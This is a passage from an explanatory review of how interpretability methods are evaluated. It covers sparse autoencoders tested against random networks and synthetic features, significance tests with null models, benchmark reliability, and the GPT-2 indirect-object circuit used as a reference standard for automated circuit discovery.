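- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens.

Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation and correlates with it. Their scores are the probability that the grader ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

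They sampled 100 directions from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Sixteen example directions from the trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, averaging about 0.85, and four from the early layers of the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks with similar accuracy. An SAE with a far smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its scores were not much lower.

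Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores could distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues likewise found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest model than in the larger ones. If that pattern is general, the scores are least informative for larger models, which people most want to understand. However, Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on the smallest.

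One measure did separate the networks. For each direction, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. If a direction is active on only one token, H is 0. If its activation is split equally among four tokens, H is 2. (The base of the logarithm only changes the units.) In the trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low. One direction in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. A direction like that is easy to label and gets a good score, but it reflects little more than which word is present.

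Some directions in the trained model also had accurate explanations despite being active on many different tokens. The random models had few if any of these. SAEs therefore do seem to find something in trained networks that they do not find in random ones, and averaging the scores hides this difference. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a first attempt at measuring abstraction, but a direction could be active on many tokens without being abstract.

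Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why SAEs work so well on random networks, both based on superposition. The first is that the input already has superposition and random weights preserve it. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of dictionary directions, written x = Dz, with the directions in D and the features in z. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the dictionary but not the features, so an SAE can still recover them. The second hypothesis is that random networks create or amplify superposition. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. They found some support for each hypothesis in small models and leave open which matters more in transformers.

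### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises these checks into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a number that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. Next they build B null models, for instance by drawing B new sets of random weights, and repeat the whole analysis on each one. The p-value, which estimates how often a null model would do at least this well, is

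p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

With B = 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just inside the usual 5 per cent limit. A probe gets this value if it is, for example, 80 per cent accurate on the trained network and less accurate on all 20 random ones. If one random network reaches 81 per cent, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. The added 1 counts the trained network among the 21. If training made no difference, each of the 21 would be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would come first by chance one time in 21. With B = 100, p stays below 0.05 even if four random networks match or beat the trained one.

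The paper's opening demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Some of the main patterns in its activations correlated with the labels at the 5 per cent level, without correction for the number of tests. Like the salmon's voxels, these correlations would probably not survive such a correction. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted the labels better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still gives "terrible" the same embedding each time, so a probe can learn that reviews containing it tend to be negative.

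An appendix applies the test with B = 100 to three probing tasks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT were far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The advantage grew in later layers, so the test may have missed a modest effect. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

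The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so training added geographical information to the layers, although the improvement was small in absolute terms. A researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was mostly in the embeddings.

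### What each null model can test

The last result depended on keeping the embeddings. If the researchers had randomized those too, the test would have shown that training mattered but not where the information came from. Null models differ in what they remove, so a finding can pass one and fail another.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight random | The architecture and a fixed embedding for each token | Did training contribute to the finding? |
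| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the finding depend on that block? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early | Does the finding need the rest of training? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular neurons? |
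| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the analysis have fitted meaningless labels? |

Some of these controls are useless for some methods. Rotating the activations makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because its weights can be rotated to match, but it would undermine a claim that one neuron detects whiskers. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem with the film-review result, because the random network's activations carry information about which words are in a review.

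### When the random network's result is correct

One objection to testing interpretability methods on random networks is that a positive result may be correct. A dead salmon has no response to a photograph, so every active voxel is an error. But a random network does receive the text, and much of the text's structure survives in its activations. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. Adebayo and colleagues likewise note that untrained image networks can produce useful representations because of their architecture alone.

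The objection is right about the result, but it does not support the usual conclusion. A probe can read sentiment from the activations of a random BERT even though that network has not learned to represent sentiment, so the probe's accuracy alone does not show that a network learned to do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore focuses on how much the trained network improves on the random one. It also warns against concluding that the layers that failed the parts-of-speech test contain no information about parts of speech. They do contain it, and the test shows only that random layers would have passed on about as much.

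### "Better methods, not statistics"

Someone who thinks methods are scarce could accept all these results and conclude that guided backpropagation, linear probes and automated scores each have their own defects, and that researchers should replace them with better tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this position under the heading "Better methods, not statistics". It replies that many of the better tools proposed so far are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time, including limits on how complex a probe may be, checks of SAEs on held-out data, and comparisons with random networks. Recognising them as statistics would make it easier to apply them consistently and to see which problems they leave unsolved.

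The history of saliency maps supports this reply. Guided backpropagation dates from 2014, and researchers could have discovered the problem that year by trying it on a random network. This required no new technique, but they were not in the habit of making the comparison. By the test used for the microprocessor, the fault lay in baseline knowledge, because researchers accepted maps that an available check would have shown to be unreliable.

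But the reply applies to some of the remedies better than others. The same list includes amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. This is a new intervention that more careful use of an ordinary probe would not have provided. Heap and colleagues' comparison showed that the automated scores were inadequate, but they needed a different measure to find out what the scores missed.

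Computing time is also a larger obstacle for some methods than for others. According to the paper, several null models need no more than one extra run of the network. That is true for a probe, which takes little time to train, but an SAE has to be trained again for every null model. Heap and colleagues report about 70 hours on one high-end processor for each version of their largest model. Twenty random versions, the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would take around 1,400 hours.

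Even if an explanation beats every random network, rival explanations may beat them too. The paper calls ruling out dead-salmon results "a low bar" and regards this lack of identifiability as the deeper problem. It recommends more targeted interventions on the network to choose between the remaining explanations, but researchers do not yet know which interventions would distinguish them in large networks.

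## Sparse autoencoders tested on known and random features

Heap and colleagues randomized a language model and trained ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on it. In two later checks, researchers trained SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen, and trained SAEs on a real language model while holding part of the SAE at random values.

### What good reconstruction is supposed to prove

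An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and the entries of z, called latents, are the amounts of each. The function σ sets most latents to zero. In the original design it simply replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

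L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of its dictionary, which pushes general concepts to the front.

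Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot compare D with them. Instead, they have argued indirectly that if a dictionary rebuilds activations accurately from a few directions at a time, those are probably the directions the network uses. This argument can fail. Suppose a network has two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 4), which is 3 of the first plus 4 of the second. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild this exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is then 5λ, compared with 7λ for the true features, so training favors a direction that is neither feature. That direction would fit (4, 3) poorly, but a dictionary with thousands of entries may have another that fits it well.

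### 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the argument on artificial activations with 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and each feature was a random direction. They gave every SAE 3,200 dictionary directions and a target of 20 active latents, so a perfect answer was possible. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also compared each true feature with the closest dictionary direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example above, the cosine similarity is 0.6 for one feature and 0.8 for the other.

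In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 for the most common to about one in 316,000 for the rarest. All four SAE designs explained around 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 60 per cent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest.

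TopK did much better when every feature was equally common, recovering 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its limit applies to every activation separately, which gives training fewer other ways to reconstruct the data. They did not test this explanation, and TopK showed no such advantage on a real language model.

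The methods were at fault here by the test used for the microprocessor, because the answer was known and three of the four designs missed it. But reconstruction was also a poor indicator of which SAEs had failed.

### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

For the second check, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 dictionary directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

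- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions. Training can move each one, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, which largely determine the texts that activate each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

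The researchers scored the SAEs on explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The automated interpretability score is the grader's accuracy in detection scoring. Sparse probing tests how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive, and guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers take a sentence like "Paris is in France", swap in latents from "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score is the average of success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others.

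These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

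Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which somewhat overstates how well the baselines did. Their main comparison uses the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. They also ran significance tests covering two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs per version, these tests can easily miss a real difference.

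The baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active, which is all that sparse probing and automated interpretability depend on. The soft-frozen decoder can still move substantially toward true features under its limit of 0.8. For example, a direction could be 0.8 times its random starting point plus 0.6 times a true feature perpendicular to it, which would give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned part to about 0.31. At that limit the sparse-probing score was still 0.64 and the causal-editing score 0.68, so this freedom explains only some of the baselines' success.

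The experiment is stronger evidence against the measures than against the SAEs. Sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some will track almost any concept by chance, much as some of the dead salmon's voxels tracked the photographs. In causal editing, an edit that does nothing should still score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

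### A benchmark with correlated and nested features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Unlike the 3,200 random features, some of these features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 form 128 trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as a golden retriever must be a dog. Features with the same parent are never active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 directions, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has room for.

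They use two measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs dictionary directions with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages over the n pairs:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, fᵢ)|

Each dictionary direction has a closest true feature. Uniqueness is the number of different features among these, divided by the number of directions. If the closest features to four directions are dog, dog, cat and horse, uniqueness is 3/4. The benchmark also uses F1 to score whether each latent is active at the right times. F1 is high only if the latent is active for most occurrences of its feature and few of its activations are false positives. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest among the SAEs, at about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

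Matching-pursuit SAEs gave the most surprising result. These SAEs choose directions one at a time, taking the direction that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the process on the remainder. They reconstructed activations best of all the designs tested, so anyone choosing a design by reconstruction would have chosen them, but they recovered features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more. As expected, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well, but matching pursuit reconstructed them better while recovering the features worse. The likely reason is that when directions overlap more, the remainder after each subtraction is more likely to resemble some direction by chance, and the SAE can use that chance match to reduce its error.

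Tests on known features have not yet produced a stable ranking of designs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 at 20 active latents, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, found Matryoshka the best of their five designs. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Matryoshka SAEs also tend to have unused latents when only a few are allowed to be active at once, which may explain part of the disagreement.

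### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Most comparisons of SAEs on real models use a set of tests called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench's measures in three ways. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and ran versions of three of the tests on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare the scores with how well each SAE recovered the known features. The last check used 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one made from the true features.

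Two measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male, and measures how much deleting a few latents reduces the confusion. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents linked to one class and checks that only the probe for that class becomes less accurate. When these tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On the synthetic data, targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting of ten latents had essentially no rank correlation with MCC (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at ten latents and −0.64 at 500. Even at ten, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

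Sparse probing was the most reliable type of measure: for concepts that an SAE could be expected to represent at least in part, its rank correlation with MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the study. But sparse probing cannot distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. On one task, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99 per cent accurate, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

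Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known features, because artificial features have no words or facts attached to them. Those are the two measures on which the soft-frozen baseline came closest to the trained SAE or beat it. Chanin also estimated the noise in sparse probing. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, with five datasets and one latent, two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Their best baseline scored 0.029 below the trained SAE. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a modest advantage would still be hard to detect. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but the synthetic tests had shown that it was a poor indicator of recovery.

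### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this method can mislead. The sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT often seemed to share one simple concept, but sentences from another dataset could suggest a different concept for the same neuron. For example, a neuron's strongest examples might all mention lemons in a cookery corpus but yellow paint in a corpus of car reviews. They advised researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets.

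Strongly activating examples also cannot show when a latent fails to respond. A latent labelled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asking it to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new passages activate the latent. They don't use a written description of the latent, because a low score could then result from a poor description.

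They applied the method to an SAE with about a million directions, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 (about 6 per cent) responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 (about 2 per cent) to at most a fifth, so most of these latents passed. To rule out bad writing by the language model as the cause of the failures, annotators who did not know where each passage came from compared it with the latent's own examples. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it.

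Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79 per cent of the latents in the largest SAEs, so the averages across all latents could be quite different.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied less common latents, active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations, in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. When they raised k from 32 to 128, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. A higher k lets in latents that barely outrank their competitors, and a small change in wording can push those below the cutoff. Adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked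 above their closest competitors raised sensitivity by about nine percentage points, so a better method fixed part of the problem. By contrast, Tian and colleagues had found that sensitivity fell in larger dictionaries and rose with the number of active latents. The two groups used different SAE designs, models and kinds of rewording, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

### Which latents would turn up again

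If an SAE finds the network's own features, retraining it from a different random start should recover most of them. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which such runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. This casts doubt on treating a single SAE's dictionary as a list of what the network represents. The other 70 per cent may still be real, because if a network has far more features than an SAE has room for, two runs could each find a different set of real ones. To check whether they are real, researchers would need to know the network's true features.

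Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to separate real latents from accidental ones statistically. For each latent he generates a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no information of its own about the label that the researcher wants to predict. A classifier receives both, and the latent's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

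where β is the weight the classifier gives the latent and β̃ the weight it gives the knockoff. If a latent is useless, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of latents below −t is an estimate of how many useless ones are above t. The method uses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and this keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q.

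Enkhbayar applied this to film-review sentiment, using the 512 most active latents of an SAE on a small Pythia model, with q = 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have scored below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a bell curve, which is a doubtful fit because latents are often exactly zero. He also describes the other 75 per cent of latents as noise or spurious correlations. This is too strong, because a latent for cooking would fail a test about sentiment however faithfully it represented cooking. Passing the test does not show that the network learned the feature either, since a probe can also predict sentiment from a random BERT.

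### SAEs against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) test whether SAEs help with a practical task, which avoids the question of true features. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and trained probes on either the activations of Gemma-2-9B or up to 128 SAE latents computed from them. If latents correspond to concepts, they should be especially helpful when data are scarce or unreliable.

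For most of the tests, they imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and they compared the results on new data with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, the standard ordinary probe.

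They also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent ranked English texts containing the phrase "living room" above texts without it 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, and the figure fell to 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute part of it to a weak baseline. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets when they used only the last token of a text. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use the whole text, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes were also given a good way of using it. Chanin notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has since reduced its work on SAEs, got a similar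 result on a safety-related task.

Kantamneni and colleagues do not regard their results as "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm". They point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. If so, an SAE probe's loss to logistic regression is weak evidence about whether the SAE has found those features.

### The case for keeping SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that the artificial data are unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be straight directions, that they had to guess how correlated and crowded the features should be, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They still treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real model.

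That argument fails if the artificial data are harder than real activations in other respects, as they may be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In their data, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. The test by Korznikov and colleagues was considerably more crowded, since a rough calculation gives a little under 0.4 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. An SAE could fail that test and do better on a real network.

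Korznikov and colleagues consider a possible objection to the random baselines, that SAEs represent concepts with groups of latents and so tests of single latents underrate them. They report that when a probe could use five latents, trained SAEs were only 3 to 8 per cent ahead of the best baseline. They add that researchers mostly label and edit latents one at a time, so the objection would undermine the usual way of using SAEs. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and do not claim to have refuted SAEs.

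The best defence of SAEs is that they can help researchers find things they were not looking for. A probe needs labels, so someone must already have thought of the concept. Tian and colleagues list several uses of SAEs that do not require choosing a concept in advance, including exploring training data and finding unexpected information in a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with the dataset on 25 per cent of them. Logistic regression also flagged many of the same sentences, but the researchers checked this only after noticing the problem through the latent.

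This kind of discovery doesn't require the latent to be one of the network's own features. Anyone can confirm that a sentence is ungrammatical by reading it, and a partly random dictionary might have pointed to the same mistakes. But a researcher who uses latents as the parts of a circuit does need them to be the network's own features, because the explanation is wrong if the network does not compute with those parts.

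## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 as a reference standard

The most studied circuit in any language model consists of attention heads, not SAE latents. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Other researchers soon began using this circuit as the correct answer when testing new methods, although nobody could independently verify it.

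### Three steps and 26 attention heads

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this. They generated sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, so for the sentence above

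logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over many sentences, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the same model, probably because it counts any next word other than the right name as an error, while Wang and colleagues compared only the two names.

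To find the circuit, they started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they replaced the signal that one head sends to a later part of the model with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for a large change in the logit difference. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first one. Induction heads do the same job by another route, with help from previous token heads.
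- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
- Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over if the ordinary name movers stop working.

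The backup heads surprised the researchers, who found that ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. The explanation also leaves out the layers of neurons. The model cannot do the task when every one of these layers after the first is ablated, but the researchers did not work out what the layers contribute.

### The tests that came with the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its activation with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

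Faithfulness can miss half a mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working and the model does not. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and the model M and measures the gap

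|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. For minimality, they showed that each head changes the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone.

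They also tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the published circuit. Removing heads at random easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but searching for the worst-case removals found gaps about as large in both circuits.

The explanation did lead to one successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit. The original paper gave good evidence that these heads matter, but also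 clear warning that the list was incomplete.

### From finding to answer key

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and neuron layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Starting from the output, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge with its value from a corrupted sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge permanently and moves to the next.

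The researchers tested ACDC against known circuits. Two were compiled from short programs, and people had found several others by hand, including the indirect-object circuit, which has 1,041 edges. An edge that both ACDC and the reference circuit included was a true positive, and one that only ACDC included was a false positive. Varying ACDC's threshold traces a curve of true positives against false positives, and the area under it is the score, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC beat two rival methods on the indirect-object circuit. On another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

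A score of this kind measures agreement with the reference, so if the reference is wrong, a less accurate method can score higher. Suppose a model has 100 edges and uses 10 of them for a task. The published circuit lists 8 of those 10 and 2 that do nothing. A method that finds exactly the right 10 edges has a true positive rate of 8/10, or 80 per cent, and a false positive rate of 2/90, or about 2 per cent. A method that reproduces the published list, including its mistakes, has a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.

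Such shared mistakes are quite likely here. ACDC automates the patching experiments people had been doing by hand, so it may well miss the same things they did, and its agreement with them is only partly independent confirmation. Where the two disagreed, the reference was sometimes right. For example, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, because removing a part that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits probably include superfluous edges and omit important ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. They therefore also compared circuits by how closely each reproduced the model's predictions, which requires no reference.

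Later work has not always heeded the warning. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the manual circuits as its "reference standard" and ranks a new method above ACDC partly on that basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, states that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for the indirect-object task, which is more than ACDC's inventors claimed. The circuit is also now so familiar that language models can describe it, so an AI agent asked to discover it might simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

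### Overlap without faithfulness

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) asked whether a circuit that resembles the reference also behaves like the model. They examined edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast substitute for testing each edge separately. EAP scores all the edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the model's error. Circuits found with EAP had overlapped well with those found by hand.

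On the indirect-object task, circuits built from exact patching scores soon reproduced more than 80 per cent of the model's performance, while EAP's levelled off at about 60 per cent. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the performance until they had about 1,000 edges. One cause was that EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first neuron layer, without which little else works. A measure of overlap gives that edge the same weight as any other. Averaging the gradient over several blends of the normal and corrupted inputs, as integrated gradients does for saliency maps, corrected the score.

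Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit for one task on another. The overlap between two circuits correlated strongly with faithfulness overall (0.86 for nodes), mostly because very similar circuits did well on each other's tasks and very different ones did badly. At intermediate levels, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. For example, the circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61 per cent faithfulness on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 20 per cent on categories.

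But faithfulness cannot simply replace overlap, because a circuit can score well on faithfulness by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, as the smaller indirect-object circuit did. Measuring overlap with a complete reference would reveal the omission, but no one has such a reference.

### Faithfulness changes with the ablation

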